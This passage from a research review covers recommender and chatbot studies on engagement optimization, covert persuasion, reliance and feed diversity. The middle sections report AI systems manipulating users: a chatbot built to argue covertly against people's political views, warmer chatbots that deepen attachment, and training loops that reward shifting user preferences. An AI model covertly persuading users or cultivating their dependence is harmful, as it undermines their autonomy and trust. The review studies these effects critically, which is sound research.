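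Even without an outer loop, Q-learning settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner overrated cooperation because it tended to repeat its last action, so when it cooperated, it was often also benefiting from having cooperated before.

In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also caused larger changes in users' interests and faster changes in the mix of users. Krueger and colleagues built these effects on users into the simulation, so it shows how a training method can exploit them, not how large they are in reality. They tried *context swapping*, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner gets the benefits of its actions. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

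A company can create a similar outer loop without meaning to. Suppose it trains several feeds to predict only the next click, runs each for three months, and keeps the one whose users return most often. A feed that happened to make people more dependent would have an advantage. A short horizon therefore has to apply to how the company chooses between systems as well as how it trains them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

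The largest direct test of whether small influences add up in ordinary chatbot use found very little effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot over the same period, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

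| Treatment | Average shift, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect on support for the payment was too small to distinguish from zero, partly because the chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen it because it relates to everyday conversations about work and money. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered it.

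Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. After adjusting for it, the estimated effect on people who did receive covert arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views didn't shift more. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

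Some of the covert effect may also have faded before the final survey, while the open conversation took place during the survey. The covert effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, among people who had an opening to discuss the policy in the last 24 hours. But this group wasn't randomly assigned, since having an opening depended on what people chose to talk about.

Covert influence also had drawbacks for the platform. Users of the arguing chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. In Oberman's terms, these attempts at influence may have made future influence harder.

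This is strong evidence that occasional hidden arguments need not add up to a large change of opinion. It is weaker evidence about optimization, because the chatbot followed a fixed and deliberately restrained instruction and didn't learn from users' reactions which approach worked. A system trained to change minds might find more effective methods. The experiment also covered only one policy for eight weeks, and tested whether people changed their views on it, not whether they came to rely on the chatbot's advice.

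### Does reliance grow?

Studies of companionship and personal advice come closer to what Oberman calls cultivation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it act either warmer and more eager for a relationship or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

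On a 100-point scale, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Over the month, the warmer versions made people more attached to the chatbot. People felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and relied on it slightly more, by about 3 points. Sadness at parting grew with every version, and faster with the warmer ones, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

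The early appeal of the warmer versions is a problem for both resets and short horizons. In Oberman's model, cultivating reliance lowers approval at first, and the advisor needs time to regain it. But if people like messages that encourage reliance from the start, even an advisor that considers only the next rating will send them. Kirk and colleagues warn that short-term ratings, like those typically used in training, overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run. A shorter horizon could therefore make chatbots seek attachment more.

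A reset also has to change the person's habit of relying on the chatbot. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when only the chatbot forgets. In the study, 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one knew the person's answers to a long survey, and one started afresh each day. Over time, people felt closer to all three versions and became more willing to take their advice. Closeness grew at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot remembered them. Deleting a chatbot's memory may therefore leave much of the person's attachment in place. However, five days is short, and because every participant used a chatbot, the study can't show how their attitudes would have changed without one.

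Reliance may also grow because the alternatives become less attractive. In the longest study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people sought advice from a chatbot every other day for three weeks, and the flattering version made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. After the five days in *Tailored to you*, people who had used the chatbot without memory or the one with memory were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Those whose chatbot used their survey answers showed no such drop for friends or experts.

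None of these studies measures ε, the share of decisions that follow a chatbot's advice. They mostly ask people how they feel. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial, used questionnaire items such as "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." People can feel attached to a chatbot and still ignore its advice, or follow its advice every day without feeling attached. A better test would give people some bad advice at the start and again months later, and count how often they took it. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people would accept a chatbot's impossible suggestions for using a household object, and found no significant difference between versions of the chatbot. But they ran the test only after the fifth session, so it can't show whether reliance had grown.

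## What does injecting diversity into a feed do to what people consume?

Injecting diversity into a feed reduces the share that the engagement ranking fills, though the ranking may optimize the rest as hard as before. How this changes what people watch or hear depends on how the designer adds the variety and whether the ranking later learns from people's responses to it.

### Ways to add variety

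The simplest way to inject diversity is to reserve some slots in the feed for exploration. The designer can fill these slots at random or with items the system has little data on, such as new uploads.

Re-ranking keeps the engagement scores but changes the order so that the list isn't repetitive. A common version, *maximal marginal relevance*, builds the list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item with the highest value of

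w · (engagement score) − (1 − w) · (similarity to the closest item already in the list)

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the engagement score counts. A *determinantal point process* compares whole lists instead. For a list of two items, it multiplies the squares of their scores by one minus the square of their similarity, and chooses each possible pair with probability proportional to the result. Two nearly identical clips therefore have almost no chance of appearing together, however high their scores.

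A designer can also cap similar items, for example by allowing no more than two clips from the same creator in any ten.

### Injection on the catalogue

In the invented catalogue, the proxy maximizer shows only compulsive clips, worth −5 each, while a random clip is worth 0.628. If the designer replaces 20% of the maximizer's feed with random clips, the average value is

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0.628 ≈ −3.87

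The feed is still very harmful because the other 80% is as optimized as before. Even if every injected clip were useful, the average would rise only to −3.8. Random clips would have to fill about 89% of the slots for the feed to do the user no net harm.

Injection guarantees that every clip appears with some minimum frequency, but unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't limit how common a clip can become. If 20% of slots are random, every clip appears at least a fifth as often as it would under random choice. Compulsive clips still fill 80.2% of the feed, about 80 times their ordinary share.

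This arithmetic treats each clip separately, so it leaves out a way injection could help more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an item that fails to hook the user's impulsive side gives them a chance to stop. If the designer replaces a fifth of the model's very moreish feed with equally valuable items that never hook anyone, the model's formulas imply that sessions shorten from six items to about 3.8 and the value to the user rises from 0 to about 2.2. The platform would lose over a third of its engagement.

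Re-ranking may not reduce optimization pressure, because it only adds a second objective. Suppose every topic in the catalogue has some compulsive clips, and the designer scores similarity as 1 for clips on the same topic and 0 otherwise. With w = 0.7, a compulsive clip on a new topic scores 0.7 and a useful one scores 0.42, so the feed shows a compulsive cooking clip, then a compulsive football clip, and so on. This feed is as varied as possible by the designer's measure, but each clip is still worth −5.

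A cap on topics has the same weakness. A cap of one compulsive clip in ten would work much better, because the ranking would fill the other nine slots with useful clips and the average value would be 0.4. But whoever enforced that cap would have to recognize the compulsive clips, and could then remove them all.

### Three meanings of diversity

Diversity can mean the range of things one person consumes, the differences between people, or how evenly consumption spreads across the catalogue. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give an example with four users and four items. At first each user consumes a different item. A recommender then leads all four to consume the same two. Each person now consumes a wider range, but the differences between people have disappeared and nobody consumes the other two items.

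Studies that measure different things can seem to contradict each other. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and sorted the effects by whether researchers had measured them for individuals, items or the whole system. Diversity was one of only two outcomes measured at all three levels.

### Podcasts on Spotify

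Holtz and colleagues tested what happens when a recommender optimizes only for consumption. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app. For some subscribers, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music history and demographics. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

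Personalization changed the measures of diversity in different directions. The study measured the variety in each person's listening by *Shannon entropy*, which is zero if all of the listening is in one category, such as comedy, and rises as the listening spreads evenly over more categories.

| Measure | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| Variety per person, among podcast listeners | −11.51% |
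| Variety per person, among all users | +21.16% |
| Differences between listeners' tastes | +5.96% |
| Concentration on the most popular podcasts (0 is perfectly even) | From 0.692 to 0.642 |

Variety rose among all users because someone who streams no podcasts has an entropy of zero, and personalization led many more people to start. The 11.51% fall comes from comparing the people who listened in each group, so it could partly reflect differences in who listened. To check this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened to podcasts in either group. Variety fell for these people too, and they streamed slightly fewer podcasts than they would have with the popular list, so the gain in streaming came from new listeners.

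Listening through other parts of the app, such as search, also became slightly less varied, so the shelf seems to have influenced what people looked for on their own. But the effects shrank quickly once the two-week test ended, and some disappeared.

Neither group's shelf included items chosen for variety, so these results don't show that injecting diversity would reverse the narrowing. They also don't hold for every recommender. Holtz and colleagues contrast them with an earlier experiment on product sales, where recommendations maintained or increased the variety each person bought but made purchases more concentrated overall. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020) found something closer to the Spotify result in a test on online news. Given enough data about the reader, personalized recommendations could attract more engagement than a human editor's choices, but they reduced the diversity of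 what people read.

### Better recommendations on Netflix

Optimizing for engagement does not always narrow consumption. At Netflix, a better engagement algorithm broadened consumption across the catalogue, as Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. They analysed a test on about 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test.

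The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles. Most of the gain went to moderately popular titles, and the least popular half of the catalogue gained little. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for what people played. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%.

Aridor and colleagues attribute this to *popularity bias*. A recommender has little data on less popular titles, so when its predictions of what someone would like are uncertain, it recommends a popular one. A better algorithm can identify a good match from less data, so it does this less often. None of the changes in the test deliberately favoured less popular titles.

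The two experiments agree more than their main findings suggest. At Spotify, personalization also made listening less concentrated on the most popular podcasts, though each person's own listening became less varied. The Netflix study didn't measure how varied each person's viewing was by genre or subject, so people who played more titles may have been watching more of the same kind, such as crime dramas.

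The researchers, all Netflix employees, also found that the titles people played were, on average, no better matched to them than before. People finished and liked more titles, but mainly because they watched more. The test therefore shows that engagement can rise while viewing spreads more evenly across the catalogue, but not that viewers were better off.

Random recommendations, by contrast, appear to add little diversity to what people consume. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million American Netflix users and used it to estimate the effects of other recommenders.

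| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Engagement | Diversity of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | Minimal improvement |
| Most popular titles | −12% | Large fall |
| Matrix factorization, the method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% | Large fall |

These estimates come from a model, though its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles matched a separate randomized experiment fairly well. They concern a full replacement, so they don't show the effect of a few random slots. According to the model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it, but that chance is tiny to begin with. A random slot may therefore achieve less than its designer hopes, because a feed can show people a wide range of titles without much changing what they watch.

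### Exploration and retention

Injecting unfamiliar items can also benefit the platform. A recommender that shows only items it predicts will do well collects no data on the others, so good new videos may never find an audience. But recommending items whose appeal is uncertain often lowers engagement at first, while the benefits take months to appear and are spread across all of the platform's users.

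An ordinary experiment can't handle this last problem, because if one group of users discovers a hit among new videos, the recommender will start showing it to the comparison group too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) solved this on a very large short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the videos. One group's feed reserved slots for new and little-watched videos, while the other's ranked everything as usual.

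Once enough people had responded well to a video, it left the reserved slots and had to compete on its own. Su and colleagues counted how many videos succeeded after that. Over three months, the number of successful videos was about 50% higher in the feed with reserved slots, whether success meant ten thousand further positive responses or ten million. Part of the early gain came from creators, who made more successful videos when their work had a better chance of being seen.

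To find out whether users benefit from a larger supply of good videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. Fewer of these users used the platform and had a satisfying experience each day, and the loss grew over time. The researchers conclude that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by enlarging the supply. This is plausible, but it relies on combining the results of two separate experiments. Losing videos at random may hurt users more than gaining newly discovered ones helps them, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit of a larger supply could level off.

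They also ran a more direct test of a different method, which adds exploration to the ranking itself. The system normally ranks videos by the predicted chance that the user will finish them. The new version instead used a random value from a range around each prediction. The range was wider for videos the system had less data on, so an uncertain video could sometimes outrank a safe one. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily, and people responded well to 1.25% more topics.

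Variety within a list can also increase engagement. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a live test that varied recommendations to suit different reasons users might have for visiting, such as exploring something new or returning to something familiar. The change raised the platform's main measure of enjoyment by 0.09% and daily users by 0.05%, small gains that matter commercially at the platform's scale.

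Evidence on whether people stay with a service longer is weaker. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying. This was a correlation, and it may arise because people who love music both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. The paper also found that people who diversified their listening did so by relying less on the algorithm, so it doesn't show that a more varied feed would keep them.

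All of these platforms tested variety as a way to increase engagement or satisfaction. A platform that adds variety for this reason will tend to keep the kinds that raise its measures and drop the others. It can then inject variety without lowering those measures, but the injection becomes another part of the optimization.

### When the ranking learns from injected items

An injected item also gives the ranking new information about the person who sees it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how badly this could go wrong. In 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped the boost for each user once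 one reminder had appeared in their feed.

The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The reminders reached 18% of the first group and 2% of the second. Use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the first group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, the first group's night-time use was still 3.6% higher. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a video that tells people to go to bed should give them a good opportunity to stop, but here it increased use.

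Luo and colleagues think the recommender had rarely shown some people celebrity videos because it underestimated how much they liked them. The reminder revealed this interest, and the system then changed the whole feed. In the following weeks, games, anime and celebrity entertainment made up a larger share of recommendations, while books, cars and farming made up a smaller one. People also watched a higher proportion of what appeared in their feeds.

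The random assignment makes it clear that the campaign raised night-time use, but the explanation is less certain. No group saw the reminder while using a recommender that ignored their response to it, so the experiment can't fully separate the algorithm's learning from a lasting change in what viewers wanted. The effect is also surprisingly large for a boost to at most one video, when a typical user's feed has about 400 a day. But the lasting change in recommendations fits the explanation well.

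Training a feed on responses to injected items is a serious problem for injection as a safeguard. In the invented catalogue, a feed that starts with poor predictions might not identify which clips a particular person watches compulsively. Random slots would supply data that helps identify them, and the optimized slots could then show more of them. A designer could prevent this by keeping responses to injected items out of the training data, but the platform would then lose much of the commercial benefit of exploration, which comes from learning what people like.

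### What happens over years

Field experiments last weeks or months, so researchers use simulations to study longer periods. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase records to simulate shoppers. Each shopper followed the recommender with a set probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the recommender regularly retrained on their purchases. Recommendations made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated shoppers' combined purchases on fewer products, a combination researchers call the *diversity paradox*.

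The group's later paper, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added music listening from Last.fm and compared eight recommenders over two simulated years. As before, people who followed recommendations more often had more varied consumption at the end, slightly for shopping and clearly for music. But when the researchers tracked the same people over time, their consumption became less varied in every case. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

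That conclusion goes too far. The decline happened however often people followed recommendations, even among simulated people who never did, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. When the simulated people chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from what they already consumed most, so some narrowing is unsurprising. Isolating the effect of recommendations requires comparing people who follow them with people who don't at the same point in time. People narrowed over time, but those who followed recommendations ended up less narrow than those who didn't. Rystrøm described the same pattern among real users of MovieLens.

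The diversity measure also needs careful interpretation, because it records how evenly a person divides their consumption among the items they have already tried. Someone who plays two artists equally often scores as more diverse than someone who plays a hundred artists but has favourites. With one of the recommenders, music listeners scored as more diverse without exploring more, because they spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

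The choice of recommender had a large effect on how widely consumption spread across the catalogue. For shopping, one algorithm raised the concentration of purchases from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did, on a scale where 1 means that a single product gets every purchase. Another algorithm also directed people to less popular products, and for music it produced the greatest diversity both for individuals and across the catalogue. A designer can therefore change the spread of consumption by choosing a different algorithm, without injecting diversity into the feed.

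### When novelty stops helping

More variety isn't always better for the user. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) define *exploration saturation* as the point where more exploration stops making recommendations more useful to a person. They looked for it in records of film ratings and music listening, using four recommenders whose lists differed in variety.

Usefulness often levelled off or fell as the lists became more varied. With one music recommender it fell steadily, and with another it rose at first and then levelled off. For films, usefulness changed less. It levelled off earlier for people with short histories, which suggests that one fixed amount of injected diversity might suit long-standing users better than new ones.

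These results are weak evidence of how people react to novelty, because nobody in the data saw the recommendations. Ayiku and colleagues counted a list as useful if it contained the item the person had chosen next, years before the study. An unfamiliar song that the person would have loved counts as a failure if they never came across it. This method tends to make exploration look worse than it is, especially for the items that exploration is supposed to help people find. The researchers also didn't vary the amount of exploration themselves, so differences between lists could reflect other differences between situations or users.

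*It Ain't Easy Using Normatively Motivated News Diversification* gives more direct evidence, because it experimentally varied how many alternative voices appeared in the news that 715 people received. It found that extreme diversification may reduce readers' satisfaction. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show whether people would get used to a more varied feed or grow tired of it.

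The six-week test by Su and colleagues suggests that a modest amount of exploration can raise satisfaction, so the best amount for users is probably above zero but well below a fully random feed. To find it, a platform could give randomly chosen groups different shares of injected items for several months and regularly ask people whether the feed was worth their time. In some groups, it would need to keep responses to injected items out of the ranking's training data to tell whether people were responding to the variety or to a ranking trained on more data about them.

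## Does injected diversity protect autonomy, and who should set the amount?

A feed can widen the range of clips people watch without making them more autonomous, meaning better able to act on preferences they would endorse on reflection. Most field experiments on feeds have measured political attitudes rather than autonomy. A common measure is *affective polarization*, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Researchers often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

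### Weakening the ranking

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested a popular remedy for echo chambers on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's political leaning. Such content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. Content from sources with the opposite leaning rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and content from sources with no clear leaning rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%.

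People partly offset the change by reacting to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller proportion of the opposing ones. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. One possible reason is that political posts made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw.

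Removing the engagement ranking altogether didn't significantly change attitudes either. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the same election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and politically mixed sources. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

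Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, instead made recommendations more one-sided. They built an imitation of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, people chose the next one from four recommendations. A balanced system offered two from each side of the debate, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the last video and one that disagreed.

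The slanted system changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Among conservatives, for example, the share of liberal videos was 12 percentage points lower than with the balanced system. Across three experiments, the only significant shifts in policy views were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, each in one group of one experiment. A fourth experiment, which showed some people increasingly extreme videos, found no substantial effects either. The four experiments included 8,883 people, but the average session lasted only 23 minutes, so they can't rule out an effect from months of use.

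### Why switching off may come too late

An experiment on X suggests that a ranking algorithm can influence people in ways that switching it off doesn't undo. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views on policy and current events. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

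The algorithm seems to have changed whom people followed. It showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Following those accounts would change their chronological feeds too. In a small subsample, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. Users who turned the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before.

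This is stronger evidence of lasting influence than the studies of book and film ratings, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random. The explanation is less certain, since people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from those who hadn't. The experiment also doesn't show that raising engagement was the reason the algorithm changed people's views. But it weakens the case for treating a chronological feed as a neutral baseline, since years of algorithmic suggestions may have influenced which accounts appear in it.

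### Changing particular posts

Researchers found clearer effects on polarization when they targeted particular kinds of post. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four of them. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

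The study lasted ten days, and the feeds changed only in the last seven. Among the 1,256 people who completed it, those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. These effects are small, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while they scrolled, but the difference was gone by the final survey. The changes had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted.

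An earlier test of the same idea, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), found that moving such posts down the feed reduced hostility between parties by 0.25 standard deviations compared with a feed ranked by engagement. Removing the posts reduced it by 0.20, and putting warnings on them backfired with conservatives.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test. For six months around the 2024 US election, they used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The 9,386 participants saw either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, most of which promoted posts meant to ease political hostility. One alternative replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

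On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Well-being, knowledge of the news and empathy for political opponents did not change measurably.

One of the five alternatives was a direct test of injected diversity. It inserted posts on topics that interested the user, drawn from 95 credible and politically varied news sources. It was one of only two that significantly reduced polarization on their own.

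| Change to the feed | Platform | Duration | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less from like-minded sources | Facebook | 3 months | None measurable |
| Chronological order | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | None significant |
| Chronological order | X | 7 weeks | None significant |
| Fewer hostile political posts | X | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Five alternative rankings, averaged | Facebook, Reddit, X | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

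These experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the two conducted only on X are fairly similar. Seven weeks without the engagement ranking did not significantly change affective polarization, while one week with fewer hostile posts did. For this outcome, the kind of post a feed shows seems to matter more than whether an engagement ranking chose it.

That is a problem for limited optimization, which is attractive mainly because it might reduce harm that nobody can detect. Piccardi and colleagues could reduce exposure to hostile posts only because a language model could recognize them. Their method would do nothing about cooking videos that people watch compulsively, or about any other content that harms people without obvious signs.

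### Polarization and autonomy

A feed can undermine someone's autonomy without changing their politics. It might keep a person scrolling for an hour every night when they meant to stop after ten minutes, and a survey about political parties wouldn't detect this. A person may also change their mind after reading good arguments without losing any autonomy. The null results on polarization therefore neither confirm nor refute an effect on autonomy.

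In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. They had agreed to take part in an experiment, but a platform that did the same to everyone would be changing how people feel about their political opponents without their knowledge. This would be deliberate, and it would meet the covertness criterion in Carroll and colleagues' survey of manipulation.

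Whether hiding posts would count as manipulation depends on what the platform hides. Hiding insults hardly bypasses anyone's judgement, though hiding an angry but accurate post about a politician's misconduct might, because it withholds information people would want to consider.

Researchers could test autonomy directly by asking people whether they endorse what their feed shows them and the ways it has changed them. They could also use a questionnaire like the one Varshney proposed. The feed experiments mostly measured attitudes, emotions, usage and well-being instead. Studies that give people control of a recommender come closer to testing autonomy, because they examine whether users understand the system and can make it do what they want.

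### The charge of paternalism

A designer who hides hostile posts or adds opposing views without asking users can be accused of paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good. This is a problem for a safeguard that is supposed to protect autonomy. Some people who follow politics closely want to see the angriest posts, and would still want to after careful thought. Re-ranking their feed replaces their judgement with the designer's.

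One reply is that a platform has to decide what comes first. Users didn't choose the engagement ranking either, and in the Twitter audit it selected political tweets that people wanted less than the ones in a chronological feed. This shows that we shouldn't presume engagement ranking respects people's choices better than the alternatives do, but it doesn't justify any particular replacement.

The charge is stronger against some limits than others. Making the ranking select less strongly for watch time reduces one influence on the user and doesn't require the designer to favour any opinion, whereas inserting posts to make people warmer towards their opponents adds an influence aimed at a result the designer has chosen. A limit takes little away from people if they know about it and can easily remove it, though it then protects only those who leave it on.

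### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender has to know people's *meta-preferences*, or how they feel about their own preferences. One person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, while another enjoys the same film and is glad to. Their watch time is identical, but only the second person would endorse getting more of the same.

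People also have views about how their preferences should change. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a cooking feed that changed this taste would help that person. People generally welcome changes that come from learning and experience, and object when someone else changes their preferences without permission. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, Ashton and Franklin think such a change can be manipulation even when the person knows it is happening.

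Their view leads to a criticism of Carroll's penalty on preference shifts. The penalty would discourage the feed from teaching someone to like mushrooms even if they wanted to learn. Analyzing what caused a change can't show whether the person welcomes it.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change the user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also tell people what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right.

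Consent of this kind requires a good prediction of how a recommendation will affect someone, which proved difficult even with Carroll's simulated users.

Ashton and Franklin themselves raise a more basic objection, that a recommender could shape meta-preferences too. They expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a feed can influence someone for years. If it showed a heavy user enough cheerful videos that present scrolling as harmless relaxation, the user might stop feeling guilty about the habit and approve of it when asked. Asking people what they think of their meta-preferences wouldn't solve this, because a recommender could shape those judgments too. It is unknown how easily a recommender could do this, and their short position paper includes no experiment.

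Meta-preferences are a better guide than clicks, but they also become a proxy once a system infers and optimizes them. It seems safer to let people state them directly, as settings that the system must follow and is not rewarded for changing.

### Letting people choose

*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) reports a 53-day trial of a film recommender that let its 22 participants choose how much variety they wanted. They could switch at any time between ordinary personalized recommendations and a version with 60% of its items chosen for genre variety. The recommender used *federated learning*, in which each person's device trains the model on their own viewing history and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so the history stays private.

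People clicked on 62.07% of recommendations with the diversity setting on and 65.37% with it off. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalization when they have a choice, and that diversity works best as an option rather than something the system imposes. Participants changed their settings 248 times in total, about once every five days per person, and rated their satisfaction 3.93 out of 5.

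The click rates are weak support for that conclusion. Participants chose when to use each setting, so the two rates may reflect different people or different moods. The trial logged only 1,867 recommendations, and even if they were split evenly between the settings, chance could easily explain a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Clicks are also only a proxy for how well a list serves people, so a slightly lower rate doesn't show that the varied list was worse for them. If anything, clicks fell surprisingly little given that most of the list was devoted to variety. Respect for people's choices is a better reason to make diversity optional than these numbers are.

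Giving people control doesn't guarantee that they will choose diversity. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 Americans who read political news in late 2021. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also see what the system had inferred about their interests and political leanings on eleven topics, and could correct it with sliders. The system then ranked articles using both its prediction of an up-vote and how well each article matched the slider settings.

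Among people whose first articles were very partisan, those with sliders were more likely to move to less extreme ones. Among people whose first articles were milder, those with sliders were somewhat more likely to move to more extreme ones. The articles became less politically diverse in both groups. Many people used the sliders to move from one extreme to the centre, which made their news less partisan but also narrower.

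The sliders did make people more aware of how little variety they had been getting. This awareness is closer to autonomy than anything the large experiments measured. A person who sees that their feed is narrow, understands why and decides to keep it that way has exercised autonomy, even though the feed is no more diverse. A designer who cares about autonomy should count that as a success, while one who cares about an informed public may not.

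### The work of steering a feed

People who want a better feed can already try to train it by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows mathematically why this is difficult. In its version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's thoughtful system 2 decides whether to start watching an item, but their impulsive system 1 determines how long they watch.

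Suppose a user values useful items more, but tempting items hold them for longer. The algorithm wants as much viewing time as possible, and it will keep recommending tempting items unless

chance of starting a tempting item < (minutes a useful item holds the user) / (minutes a tempting item holds the user)

assuming that the user always watches the useful ones. If a useful clip holds them for four minutes and a tempting one for ten, they have to refuse the tempting clip more than 60% of the time. Each refusal also costs them something they would have enjoyed.

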